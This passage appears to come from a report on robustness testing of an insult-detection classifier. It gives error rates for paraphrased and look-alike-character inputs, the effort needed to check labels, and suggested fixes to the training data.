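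| Insults missed in all five paraphrases | 12% |
| Contrast pairs with both labels right | 150 of 200, or 75% (69–80) |
| Human search | Four moderators, one hour each; median time to a first failure, 3 minutes |

Checking the labels takes the most time. If three people each read all 7,000 altered texts at ten seconds per text, they would need about 58 hours in total. The human search takes little time here but adds little, because anyone can find a failure within minutes in a classifier that misses 30 percent of paraphrases.

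This classifier's accuracy on altered text is 88 percent when each kind of edit counts equally, far above a 70 percent pass mark, but the full results show two problems. The classifier flags 12 percent of harmless posts that contain look-alike characters, an error rate that cleaning up the input could probably reduce. Someone who rewords an insult up to five times also gets it past the classifier about half the time. For 12 percent of the insults, every paraphrase gets through, so the developer needs to add more insults of those kinds to the training data. For another 39 percent, the label depends on the wording, and training on checked paraphrases is more likely to help.
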